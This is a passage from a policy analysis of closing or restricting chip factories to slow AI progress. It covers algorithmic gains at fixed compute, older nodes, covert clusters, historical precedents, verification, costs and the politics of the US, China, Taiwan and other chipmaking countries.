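At a very small scale, 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from better algorithms might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would deliver in a decade. Much of the apparently steady flow of new algorithms was therefore one old algorithm becoming more useful as computing power grew. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power, including on the supply of chips, could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

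The largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, the numbers a model learns, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations and sensitive to small errors. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from rewards for success. This method has produced many of the recent gains.

Forethought uses an earlier version of the study to estimate how fast algorithms would have improved with fixed hardware. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months as training runs grew from 2017 to 2025, but it would have doubled about every 13 months if they had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. A 13-month doubling time makes g about 1.9, but that figure depends mostly on the Transformer, and nobody can count on another discovery of that size. With only the improvements in the "everything else" row, g would have averaged about 1.09 over the 11 years, slightly too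 little to offset the loss of 10% of the chips each year.

This table shows what the different values would mean, with 10% of chips lost each year and usable computing power at the time of closure set at 1:

| Yearly algorithmic progress (g) | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 (small improvements only) | 0.96 | 0.9 |
| 1.9 (hardware held fixed) | 2.9 | 14 |
| 3 (the usual estimate) | 7.3 | About 140 |
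| 4 (Amodei's guess) | 13 | About 600 |

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contains an extreme version of the argument. The usual model calculates capability by multiplying the quality of algorithms, A, by training computing power, T. In the alternative model, capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, so better algorithms help only when there is enough computing power to exploit them. If A were already at least as large as T when the fabs closed, better algorithms would add nothing, and capability would equal T squared. A 10% loss of computing power would then reduce capability by 19%. The paper also suggests a reason to doubt this outcome. Researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large computers because computers were growing. If so, they would look for other kinds if the growth stopped.

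In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) says he thinks the correction for scale is small. AI companies probably compare each new model with one from a few months or a year earlier, so the difference in scale is perhaps threefold, far less than the many thousandfold difference between 2012 and 2023. In his made-up example, the usual calculation gives a yearly gain of about 3.3, and holding computing power fixed reduces it to 2.5. Davidson wants companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

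### Inventing algorithms with few chips

Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, studied how much hardware it takes to invent an algorithm. In *Compute requirements for algorithmic innovation in frontier AI models* (2025), he listed 36 innovations used in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100 chips would have been enough to develop about half of them. He concluded that caps on computing power alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

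This conflicts less with Gundlach's results than it seems to. The Transformer's inventors trained it on eight processors in 2017, but getting its full benefit took years of hardware growth. After a closure, a few researchers with old chips could therefore keep discovering valuable algorithms, but the world might lack the hardware to exploit some of them fully. The researchers might also overlook some, because an algorithm that helps only in very large training runs can look useless in a small test. Barnett's count also weights trivial and major improvements equally.

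### The faster gains of 2026

Algorithms may now be improving faster than they did in the period these studies cover. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

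Loss reflects bigger computers as well as better algorithms, so the jump doesn't justify an equal rise in g. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, it applied two years of accumulated research at once and then used hardware that had become available in the meantime. If that is right, a good part of the jump needed new chips and would not have happened after the fabs closed.

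Loss also doesn't reflect much of what has made AI more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from the stages of training after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. A company with a fixed stock of chips could therefore still improve its models a lot after pretraining. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also works better at larger scale, but admits there is no conclusive evidence.

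AI systems increasingly do AI research, and they could keep doing it on existing chips. OpenAI's chief scientist thinks this could contribute to a burst of better training algorithms as early as 2027. For the first few years after a closure, a g of about 1.5 to 3 seems reasonable, with a real chance of a higher value if AI research becomes largely automated. The value would probably fall later, as researchers used up the ideas that work at the available scale.

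### Chips from older nodes

Closing only the newest nodes would let chipmakers go on making slower AI chips. Nvidia's data sheets give a rough idea of how much slower:

| Chip | Node | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | Maximum power | Operations per watt (H100 = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 12 nm | 125 | 300 W | 29% |
| A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 312 | 400 W | 55% |
| H100 (2022) | 5 nm generation | 989 | 700 W | 100% |

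An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100 and eight times as fast as a V100. A datacentre full of V100s would need more than three times as much electricity as one full of H100s to do the same work, and even more in practice, because the work would involve more communication between chips.

These ratios exaggerate the effect of the node, because Nvidia's designs improved too. The three chips are almost the same size, just over 800 square millimetres. The H100 has 3.8 times as many transistors as the V100, mostly because of the newer node. The rest of its eightfold advantage comes from better design and more power. An engineer working at 12 nm today could probably make a chip considerably better than the V100. Google's first TPU, from 2015, used a 28 nm process and could still perform 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about a twentieth of the H100's speed. It could only run models,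 not train them, and its slow memory often limited its speed.

Algorithmic progress would make up an eightfold loss of speed in about two years if algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year (g = 3), or in a little over three years if they become 1.9 times as efficient (g = 1.9). It would make up the loss from moving back to 7 nm in only one to two years.

Fabs using older nodes could also make replacements for chips that failed. If a tenth of 65 million H100-equivalents failed each year, about 20 million A100s could replace them. Assuming 40 good chips from each wafer, that would take roughly half a million wafers a year, somewhat more than the big American designers used for AI in 2025. Using V100s instead would take about 1.3 million wafers a year. A rollback that left 7 nm fabs free to make AI chips might therefore leave total computing power almost unchanged, so it would also need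 a ban on AI chips.

### Hidden clusters, phones and gaming cards

Any rollback also has to deal with people who secretly keep or assemble chips. A member of the AI Futures Project said that a covert project under Plan A would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the agreement. In the group's model, such a project has about a 10% chance of building AI better than the top human experts before 2040 without being detected, and the agreement has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening by then.

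A thirtyfold cut could still leave enough computing power for a large training run. A thirtieth of OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025 would be about 57,000 H100-equivalents. Running at 40% of full speed for 100 days, that hardware could perform 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about twice Forethought's figure for a training run today. Intelligence agencies could probably find a single datacentre of that size, so anyone cheating would have to split the chips among several sites and accept slower training.

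Phones and ordinary computers are a much weaker substitute. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Their small chips lack memory and the links between distant devices are slow, so the devices lose much of their combined speed waiting for each other. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of leading models, and it used AI chips. A government could perhaps force enough people to take part, but it could hardly keep that secret.

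That protection would weaken with time. If training a model needs 5–10% of the world's devices today, training an equally capable one four years from now would need about 0.1% if g is 3, or 0.4–0.8% if g is 1.9. Somebody might build a network that large with hijacked computers, though slow connections would remain a problem.

Gaming graphics cards are more worrying than phones. A contributor to MIRI's draft treaty thinks an H100 is probably less than ten times as fast as the best gaming card. The main limitation of gaming cards is memory. An RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, compared with 80 for an H100. A ban on AI chips that didn't cover gaming cards would still let people buy them as a substitute, especially for running models or testing new algorithms.

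### Whether a pause would store up a sudden jump

Critics of a pause often warn of an overhang. In the usual version, governments stop AI development while chips keep improving, and when the pause ends, companies suddenly train much larger models. Society would then have less time to adjust than if progress had been steady.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress. The closest was the land speed record, which nobody broke between 1939 and 1947 and rose little until 1963. It then climbed rapidly for two years because car builders could finally buy jet engines, which had improved during and after the war, but it still did not quite return to its old trend. Fibre-optic cables show a clearer pause and recovery, but a technical difficulty, not a ban, caused the pause.

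AI Impacts suggests several reasons why a jump after a ban is rare. Temporary bans tend to last, and governments usually replace them with other restrictions. Investors and skilled people move elsewhere. If the banned industry was a major customer for some input, as AI is for fast processors, suppliers have less reason to improve that input.

Closing the fabs would prevent the usual kind of overhang, because hardware would not improve, but better algorithms could accumulate instead. Forethought points out that an algorithm that gives a threefold gain today might give a hundredfold one with much more computing power. If researchers found several such algorithms during a closure, each new batch of chips afterwards would be far more useful for AI than the same batch today.

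OpenAI's results in 2026 may be a small example of this. If gw is right, research accumulated for two years and then produced results within a few months. AI Impacts would probably not count it, because the delay was technical, but it shows that accumulated research can produce a rapid gain in AI. According to Lorica, Anthropic has raised a similar concern that companies could use limits on pretraining as time to find better ways to train models.

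The speed of any jump would depend on how quickly chip production could resume. The benefit of stored-up algorithms could arrive within months if the fabs had switched to other products, or gradually over years if governments had destroyed the equipment.

### What each depth of rollback would do

The four depths of rollback would leave very different amounts of hardware. These estimates assume that 10% of chips fail each year and that rollback begins at the end of 2026:

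| Depth of rollback | H100-equivalents after five years |
|---|---|
| None, if the stock doubles each year | 1.6 billion |
| 1. Freeze research on chipmaking | About 165 million, if yearly sales stay at the 2026 level |
| 2. Stop making AI chips | About 40 million |
| 3. Close the newest nodes | 40–65 million, depending on what older nodes may make |
| 4. Destroy the equipment and disperse the teams | About 40 million, and 23 million after ten years |

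A freeze on research would slow AI progress, but the stock of chips would still more than triple, and it would grow further if chipmakers built more fabs. Stopping the production of AI chips would slow progress much more, though the leading companies might not notice the full effect for several years. Also closing the newest nodes would slow progress little further in the short run, unless designers had found a way around the ban on AI chips. The main benefit of closing them would be that production would be harder to restart.

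None of these measures alone would stop AI progress while g stayed above about 1.11. Destroying the equipment comes closest, because it could keep hardware scarce until researchers had few useful algorithms left to find at that scale. To stop progress sooner, governments would also have to restrict algorithm research, as MIRI's draft treaty would.

To reverse the growth in AI's usable computing power, societies would have to remove chips from datacentres. Taking away 90% of the world's AI chips would immediately cut usable computing power to a tenth. If 10% of the remaining chips failed each year, better software would restore the original level in about two years if it tripled the computing power usable from each chip every year, or about four years if it multiplied it by 1.9. Most of the confiscation would have to happen in the United States, which has received 72% of the world's AI computing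 power since 2022, compared with about 10% for China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

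## What the precedents imply for closing chip factories

Most of the rollbacks that lasted took away something its owners could do without. Where the loss kept hurting the governments that had to enforce it, as in occupied Germany and Taiwan, those governments began to retreat within a few years. Given the demand for chips, this pattern suggests that closing chip factories would be hard to sustain, although they are easier to monitor than most of the things governments have tried to ban.

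| Case | Who enforced it | Rivals outside | Substitute | Losers compensated | Cheating visible | Knowledge | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokugawa limits on guns | Shogun, lords, villages | Foreign powers, distant until 1853 | Hardly needed in peacetime | Some gunsmiths | Poorly | Kept, but dated | About 200 years, though guns never disappeared |
| Versailles arms limits | Allied officers, until 1927 | Soviet Union, which hosted German training | None | No | Partly | Kept, partly abroad | About 15 years, with constant evasion |
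| German heavy industry | Occupying armies | The occupiers became rivals | American machinery, for scarce dollars | No | Yes | Kept | About 3½ years |
| Chemical weapons | Inspectors and member states | Four states | Other weapons | Rarely | Large plants yes, laboratories no | Kept | Since 1997, with violations |
| Biological weapons | Nobody | Few, but the Soviet Union cheated inside the treaty | Nuclear weapons, for some | No | Rarely | Kept | Since 1975, on paper |
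| CFCs | Governments, backed by trade bans | Almost none | Yes | In poorer countries | Yes, after about five years | Kept | Since 1996 in rich countries, 2010 elsewhere |
| German reactors | National government | Other nuclear countries | Coal, gas, wind, solar | Partly | Yes | Fading | Since 2023 |
| Taiwanese reactors | National government | Other nuclear countries | Imported gas | State-owned | Yes | Kept | Restart plan within a year |
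| South African bombs | Own government, then inspectors | Other nuclear powers, none an urgent threat | Better relations with the West | Hardly | Mostly | Partly kept | Since about 1990 |
| EUV machines denied to China | Netherlands, under American pressure | China itself | Older DUV machines | No | Mostly | Spreading through recruits | Since 2019 |

The last row describes a denial, since China never had EUV machines to give up.

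### What the lasting bans share

South Africa's government had no more use for its nuclear bombs. The main owners of chemical weapons had largely decided to get rid of theirs before the treaty, and refrigerator makers had redesigned their products around CFC substitutes. Most treaty members would have gained little by breaking the bans. The cases differ in almost everything else. The chemical weapons treaty has inspectors, unlike the CFC treaty. Rich countries paid Chinese and Indian firms to close CFC plants, while many of South Africa's weapons engineers lost their jobs.

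Lost knowledge doesn't explain any of the lasting bans. Chemists still know how to make sarin and CFC-11. This weakens the case for dispersing chip engineers, which would slow a country that wanted its fabs back but wouldn't make it want them less.

Being able to detect cheating isn't enough either. Allied soldiers could walk into any German factory, and nobody could have run a secret reactor in Taiwan, but those policies still failed because the enforcers changed their minds.

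### Why the list may mislead

Ten cases are too few to give a success rate, and they weren't chosen at random. In his survey for Verfassungsblog, Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate how often societies have held back, because weapons that were never built leave less evidence than arms races do. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked. Governments dropped most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

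His correction applies mainly to unfinished technologies. Closing a working industry leaves behind buildings, payroll records and angry former employees, so historians have probably not overlooked many successful rollbacks. Most of Maas's examples are decisions not to build or deploy something, so the survey is weaker evidence about closing fabs than one might expect from its length.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* has a similar problem. It lists technologies that people passed up despite a large incentive, but as of its last update in 2023, AI Impacts had investigated only three: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Eleven other entries, including CFCs and airships, are listed only as "plausible". Airships may not belong on the list, since aeroplanes would have outcompeted them anyway.

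The three investigated cases show that restraint can last even when it means giving up enormous benefits. AI Impacts values geoengineering at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, and estimates that forgoing infection trials for COVID-19 vaccines lost a similar sum plus 100,000 to a million lives. But no company was earning those trillions. The benefits would have been spread across the public, who hardly knew what they were missing, whereas chip profits go to companies such as TSMC and Nvidia, which report them every quarter.

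Countries gave up technologies most easily when development took a long time, the payoff was uncertain and nothing could be sold along the way. It also helped when a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked the technology. Maas finds these features weak or missing in AI, and he doesn't claim that the record favours restraint there. They are weaker still in chipmaking, which has made money at every step for sixty years. Public dislike of AI has grown since he wrote in 2022, but few people dislike phones, which also need chips.

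### Checking that a fab has closed

Governments could verify a complete shutdown of chip factories more easily than almost any other limit on AI. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) propose a worldwide "chip production moratorium" and argue that rival states could each verify it without the other's help. They give their top grade for readiness to watching for new fabs and confirming that old ones have shut down. They give the middle grade, meaning that significant effort would be needed, to inspecting working fabs and controlling equipment and materials.

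The grades seem right. A fab runs day and night, so when it stops, its electricity use falls and infrared satellites can detect that it has cooled. An owner who hoped to restart it would keep filtering the air and maintaining the machines, which takes power, so a fab that still drew a fair amount of electricity after its official closure would be worth inspecting.

A ban on AI chips alone would require much closer inspection, because the fabs would stay open. The number of inspections would be manageable. Chemical weapons inspectors carry out 241 industry inspections a year among nearly 5,000 plants, while Barnett and colleagues count dozens of highly advanced fabs. If there were 50, the same number of inspections would allow almost five visits to each fab a year.

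Inspectors could also stay on site. Scher and colleagues point out that the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in nuclear facilities worldwide. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed American and Soviet inspectors to be stationed outside each other's former missile plants for 13 years, where they weighed and sometimes x-rayed large vehicles as they left.

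A missile in a lorry is much easier to find than a batch of illegal chips. A standard carrier holds 25 wafers, enough for about 1,000 processors of the H100's size if 40 on each wafer work. Inspectors would have to enter the fab and compare what it was printing with the designs it had declared. They could check again at the plants that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and package the chips, since a smuggled wafer is of little use for AI without that memory and packaging.

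Chipmakers would strongly object to inspections, because their process is their most valuable secret and an inspector might pass it to a competitor. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, which is mainly about tampering, suggests neutral auditors and ways of sharing data that protect trade secrets. It also concludes that no single check is enough.

*Dual Use Deception*, a study of arms control, describes two problems that arise when civilian and military versions of a technology look alike. States fear that a rival will cheat by passing off military activity as civilian, and they can't easily restrict the military version without restricting the civilian one. A fab that makes both phone chips and AI chips poses both problems. Closing it would remove the ambiguity about what it makes, but would also end its production of phone chips.

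The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which, as War on the Rocks notes, were the ones that needed intrusive verification. An AI treaty might similarly cover fabs and large datacentres but leave out algorithm research. That omission would make the treaty easier to sign, but better algorithms could then make up for much of the lost hardware.

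### From detection to punishment

Someone also has to act on what inspectors find. No government has ever demanded a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, says governments don't demand them when a great power backs the violator. It proposes an AI agency whose inspections would start automatically if power-grid data, chip exports or other indicators looked wrong. Governments would then not have to accuse each other, but a great power could still reject the result, and the two countries most likely to matter are both great powers.

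A national government may also struggle to control its own regions. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local factories. Scientists traced most of China's illegal CFC-11 to the area around the same two provinces. A city that had spent billions on a fab would have a stronger motive to protect it. China improved enforcement by sending inspectors from Beijing who bypassed the local authorities, and a chip treaty would probably need similar inspectors in every large country.

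### Could anyone hide a leading-edge fab?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that building a chip supply chain in secret would be very difficult. A fab needs a large and unusually clean building, a lot of power and water, and machines from a few companies whose engineers visit often. An intelligence agency that missed the building might still notice the orders for the machines. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), nuclear inspectors already use tips from national intelligence agencies, along with their own limited information, to look for sites that a state hasn't declared.

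But a secret fab would not have to match TSMC's output. At 40 working chips per wafer, 2,500 wafers would yield 100,000 chips the size of an H100. A line that finished 500 wafers a month, a tiny amount by commercial standards, could make them in five months. Without EUV, if its chips were a third as fast and only 20 on each wafer worked, the line would need 15,000 wafers and two and a half years to produce the same computing power.

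Even a small production line needs nearly every type of machine that a large one does, and it also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The owner would then need somewhere to run the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power needed for 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. That is enough to attract attention on most grids, although a government could generate it privately, since some aircraft carriers have reactors of that size.

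A great power could therefore probably run a small hidden production line for a while, but only if it had held back the machines before inspections began, as Assad's officials did with chemical weapons. Inspectors would start from a much better position than they had in Syria. ASML built every commercial EUV machine, knows who bought each one, and helps keep them running, so a missing machine would be hard to explain.

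Materials are less useful for catching a hidden fab. Spruce Pine, a mining district in North Carolina, supplies very pure quartz for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, an essay by David Krueger, mistakenly says that most of the silicon in chips comes from there. Spruce Pine would be a good place to count shipments, but the same crucibles serve old fabs and new ones. The light-sensitive coatings made specifically for EUV would be a better sign, and most of them come from a few Japanese firms.

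### How the lithography bottleneck could weaken

All this assumes that a fab needs ASML's EUV machines, which is only partly true, because SMIC has made 7 nm chips without them. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, blames a gap in the export controls. Chinese buyers took 70% of the immersion DUV machines that ASML sold in 2024, according to AEI, and upgraded some of them after delivery. The export rules allowed this because they applied to machines above a certain performance and to named buyers, and took too little account of what a fab could do with the equipment. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) also describes these DUV machines as a more immediate problem than China's EUV prototype. A treaty that counted only EUV machines would likewise miss the chips that fabs can make with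 DUV machines.

Other methods might let chipmakers do without ASML's machines. In 2023 Canon began selling a machine that presses the pattern into the coating like a stamp, and said that it could make features fine enough for 5 nm chips. In October 2025 Substrate, an American start-up, announced a lithography machine that uses X-rays from a particle accelerator. Stamping tends to leave defects, and the X-ray machine would have to be proven over years of production, as EUV was. But if either became cheap and reliable, more countries could make the most important machine in a fab, and inspectors could no longer rely on ASML's customer list to find fabs.

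MIRI's draft treaty would address this by restricting research on chip fabrication. Opponents can fairly reply that a laboratory developing a new light source would be much harder for inspectors to identify than a fab. But such a laboratory is years away from production, and its backers would still have to obtain the few hundred other machines in a fab.

### What closure would cost

Most published estimates of the effects of losing Taiwan's chips concern a war or natural disaster. In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the American Semiconductor Industry Association calculated that a year without Taiwan's foundries would cost electronics makers about $490 billion in revenue, and that replacing the foundries permanently would take at least three years and $350 billion. A 2023 paper by staff of the US International Trade Commission estimated that a large disruption in Taiwan could raise the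 price American manufacturers paid for logic chips by up to 59%.

Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's yearly output. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of a planned closure because it includes the effects of sanctions and the collapse of other trade. The $490 billion estimate is closer, but it may be too high because it covers older chips that most rollbacks would leave alone, or too low because the industry has grown a great deal since 2021 and companies could not build replacement fabs elsewhere if the closure were worldwide.

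Whether governments stop only AI chips or close whole process nodes makes a large difference, though more to TSMC's customers than to TSMC itself. TSMC might lose a similar share of its revenue either way. High-performance computing, which includes nearly all its AI work and some other products, brings in 68% of revenue, and the 5 nm and newer nodes bring in 69%.

Halting AI chip production would mainly hurt AI companies, their suppliers and their lenders. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, reports that the industry may want investors to finance up to $9 trillion of spending over five years. Nvidia's market value reached $5 trillion in October 2025. AI investment accounted for 20–40% of American economic growth that year, although the net effect on American output was smaller because American firms imported many of the chips. A sudden halt could easily cause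 a recession.

Other chip buyers would benefit from a halt. Memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, according to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a report from the think tank CSIS. Manufacturers had been moving production from ordinary memory to the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips. A ban on those chips would let them move it back, which should make phones and laptops cheaper.

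Closing whole nodes would make chips scarcer. Phone makers, carmakers and hospitals that have nothing to do with AI would compete for what the older fabs could produce. On a smaller scale, CSIS says that if ASML stopped supplying or servicing China's memory makers, their output would fall and prices would rise for device makers elsewhere.

### Who would need paying

TSMC's profit in the third quarter of 2026 was about $24 billion. Paying its shareholders 20 times annual profit at that rate would cost a government around $1.9 trillion, roughly 480 times what rich countries have contributed to the Montreal Protocol's fund. Other chipmakers, ASML, chip designers and datacentre owners would also have claims to compensation.

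The cost could be much lower than that. Germany's nuclear operators settled for €2.4 billion, which covered only part of their losses. Scher and colleagues note that the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, but a law that merely bans a product often doesn't count as taking property. Share prices would also fall as a ban became likely, which would make a buyout cheaper but hurt pension savers who had done nothing wrong.

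Compensation moves money from taxpayers to shareholders, and the real loss to society is the chips it no longer gets. Its main use is to reduce opposition. The Montreal fund reduced opposition well because the recipients could switch to making another product. Krueger's plan offers chipmakers money but no new business, so their workers, suppliers and home towns would still have reason to fight it.

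### What dispersing the engineers would achieve

Krueger argues that TSMC's knowledge is held collectively, and that no single employee knows enough to make an advanced chip. He thinks this is why Chinese industrial espionage has succeeded less against TSMC than elsewhere. If he is right, breaking up the teams would destroy knowledge that could not be stolen or preserved in documents.

The history partly supports him. Fogbank's makers could not pass on a detail they had never noticed, and China's EUV project relied on people who had worked at ASML. But the precedents also show that a small group can restart production. Fewer than a hundred Zeiss employees restarted the company in West Germany. An engineer who has worked at TSMC for twenty years won't forget most of what they know in five, and a government that wanted a fab would know whom to hire.

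Closing only the newest nodes would barely disperse the workforce. The obvious employers for a 3 nm engineer would be the fabs still running at 12 or 28 nm, where much of the work is similar. Engineers would keep up their skills there, which would undermine a treaty that depends on those skills being lost. To prevent this, governments would have to move people out of the industry altogether and wait for them to retire.

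Records would help a later team even more than they helped Britain's bomb makers. Modern fabs log temperatures, pressures and measurements for every wafer, so a good archive would contain details that nobody thought important at the time. The Fogbank impurity might have shown up in such data. Inspectors could order companies to delete their archives but could hardly prove that no copy survived.

AI could make those archives more useful by searching them for the causes of a fault and suggesting which settings to try next. The chips already in datacentres could run such a system unless governments had removed them too. But a leading-edge wafer takes around three months to process, so even a perfect suggestion could take that long to confirm, and AI can't replace a missing EUV mirror. It would probably save more time getting a finished fab to a good yield than rebuilding the suppliers. Nobody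 has tested this, and estimates of a decade or more for rebuilding the whole industry mostly don't account for help from AI.

### Watching the engineers

A rollback meant to last would probably involve some monitoring of people who could undo it. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues provides for interviews with AI researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside some organisations. It suggests that governments could extend these measures to chip engineers, but that monitoring companies might work better because a small group of engineers could not build a fab.

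Governments could sensibly limit the intrusion by registering a few thousand specialists without spying on everyone else. Scher and colleagues guess that AI hardware companies employ around a million people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that only hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to advanced AI, chip design or fabrication. That estimate seems too low for a plan to disperse whole teams, but it may be about right for the number of people whose sudden disappearance would be a warning sign.

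It would still seriously restrict the people concerned. If a treaty barred an engineer from her profession and officials checked on her jobs and trips abroad for decades, she would be about as restricted as the shogun's gunsmiths at Kunitomo, despite having done nothing wrong. An authoritarian state could also use the register against dissidents. Paying the engineers would help, as it did with former Soviet weapons scientists, though the scientists' research grants also maintained their skills.

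Some critics of AI regulation accept that regulating hardware would do the least harm. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* objects strongly to the surveillance of engineers and researchers that limits on software or publication would require, but agrees that limits on hardware are by far the most feasible without overriding individual rights. Hardware limits would apply to a few dozen factories rather than several billion computer users, so they would affect fewer people's rights.

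Closing chip factories may require less surveillance than other plans. A critic of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which computing power keeps growing under international monitoring, points out that governments would gain physical access to nearly everything people asked an AI to do. If most work and politics ran through AI, that would be close to universal surveillance. A member of the project replied that the alternatives were worse on this point, except perhaps a shutdown. If no new chips were made, governments would have less reason to monitor how everyone used them, though they would have to search harder for old chips as algorithms improved.

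Astral Codex Ten argues that people in the technology industry exaggerate such dangers. It recounts the complaint of a Washington insider who would suggest a regulation that seemed obvious and be told by people in Silicon Valley that enforcing it would require a world dictatorship. Scher and colleagues go further and argue that doing nothing is the greater threat to liberty, because whoever controlled a superintelligence, perhaps fewer than ten people, could hold power permanently. That argument is strong for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but weaker for others, because the burden of a permanent inspectorate is certain and the danger it would guard against is speculative.

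### The United States and China

Ferguson sees little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the two powers. The American government has chosen not to regulate AI, and in May 2026 President Trump postponed even an order on voluntary reviews because he thought it might endanger the American lead. The United States would lose more computing power in a rollback than any other country would.

American voters are less enthusiastic about AI. Ferguson cites a poll in which 76% thought AI needed regulation, including almost 80% of Trump voters, and reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 datacentre projects worth $156 billion in 2025. Closing TSMC is a much more drastic step than blocking a local datacentre, but a president who wanted a deal would start with some public support.

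China's government might see no need for a deal. The critic of Plan A describes China as a confident, rising power that is perhaps eight months behind in AI and ahead in batteries, robots and electricity. It might prefer to keep catching up. The AI Futures Project replied that whichever side is behind has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would become keener on one if China overtook it. Both sides would have to want a deal at the same time, which might happen only when neither was sure of winning.

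The United States and China would also disagree about where to draw the line. If the treaty closed only fabs that used EUV, SMIC's 7 nm lines would be among the best in the world, which would please China but not the United States. If it closed everything at 7 nm and below, China would lose the industry it had built to escape American pressure. A freeze on new fabs would be cheaper for both but would leave China with a fraction of America's computing power.

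The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 suggests that treaties that preserve one side's lead can work for a while, especially when everyone wants to save money. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent because the leading naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. But it allowed Japan only three tons of battleship for every five that Britain and the United States each had. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits expired two years later.

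A ban on fabs would have one advantage over the AI Futures Project's threat to destroy a cheater's datacentres, which is that governments would have clearer evidence of a violation and more time to discuss it. The critic notes that radar can show both sides in a nuclear standoff whether missiles have been launched, but experts might argue for months about whether a rival's AI had become dangerous. A new fab takes years to build, and its construction is visible in satellite images.

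### The countries that hold the factories

Taiwan would give up the most. TSMC is the centre of its economy, and many Taiwanese call the chip industry their "silicon shield" because it gives other countries a reason to defend them. Taiwan's government could hardly close the fabs without a firm security guarantee in exchange. West Germany accepted its weapons ban partly because it gained an alliance, but no Chinese government is likely to sign a treaty that gives Taiwan one. The inspection arrangement that MIRI suggests for Taiwan, modelled on the one for its nuclear plants, would solve the diplomatic problem of membership but would not provide a security guarantee.

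Few governments would stake their country's survival on the theory that removing its fabs could lower the risk of war. Some people in Taiwan might accept that theory, though, if they think the fabs also make the island more tempting to seize.

The Netherlands could do more on its own than any other country, and it has given way to American pressure before. It also has a lot to lose, since ASML's sales to China alone came to nearly $12 billion in 2024. Under a ban on new machines, ASML could earn money for years by servicing existing ones, so the Dutch might accept a freeze more readily than a plan to scrap the equipment.

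South Korea's position depends on which chips the ban covers. Chips made up about a fifth of its exports in 2024. If governments stopped only AI chips, SK Hynix and Samsung would lose their most profitable product but could still sell ordinary memory, which is in high demand. Closing advanced memory lines would be a national disaster. South Korea would also find it hard to give up any technology with military uses while its neighbour North Korea remains outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

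Japan has less leading-edge production to give up, since Rapidus has not yet begun selling chips, but its government has put ¥2.6 trillion into the company. *Pax Silica*, a study of chip alliances by Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, describes Japan as the leader in ultra-pure materials and important machinery. Japanese suppliers of these products could keep selling to older fabs. Japan might therefore accept a halt if the United States and South Korea did, though it would want assurance that China's fabs had also closed.

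Far fewer countries would have to agree to halt chip production than to end it for good. The Netherlands could stop the supply of new EUV machines almost alone, and Taiwan could stop most AI chip production. But to keep production from moving elsewhere, the United States, South Korea, Japan and China would all have to stick to the agreement through crises and changes of government. Barnett and colleagues suggest that a country might impose a moratorium unilaterally as a last resort, and that this possibility could encourage rivals to negotiate. But it could also lead them to build their own fabs first, as American export controls have led China to do.
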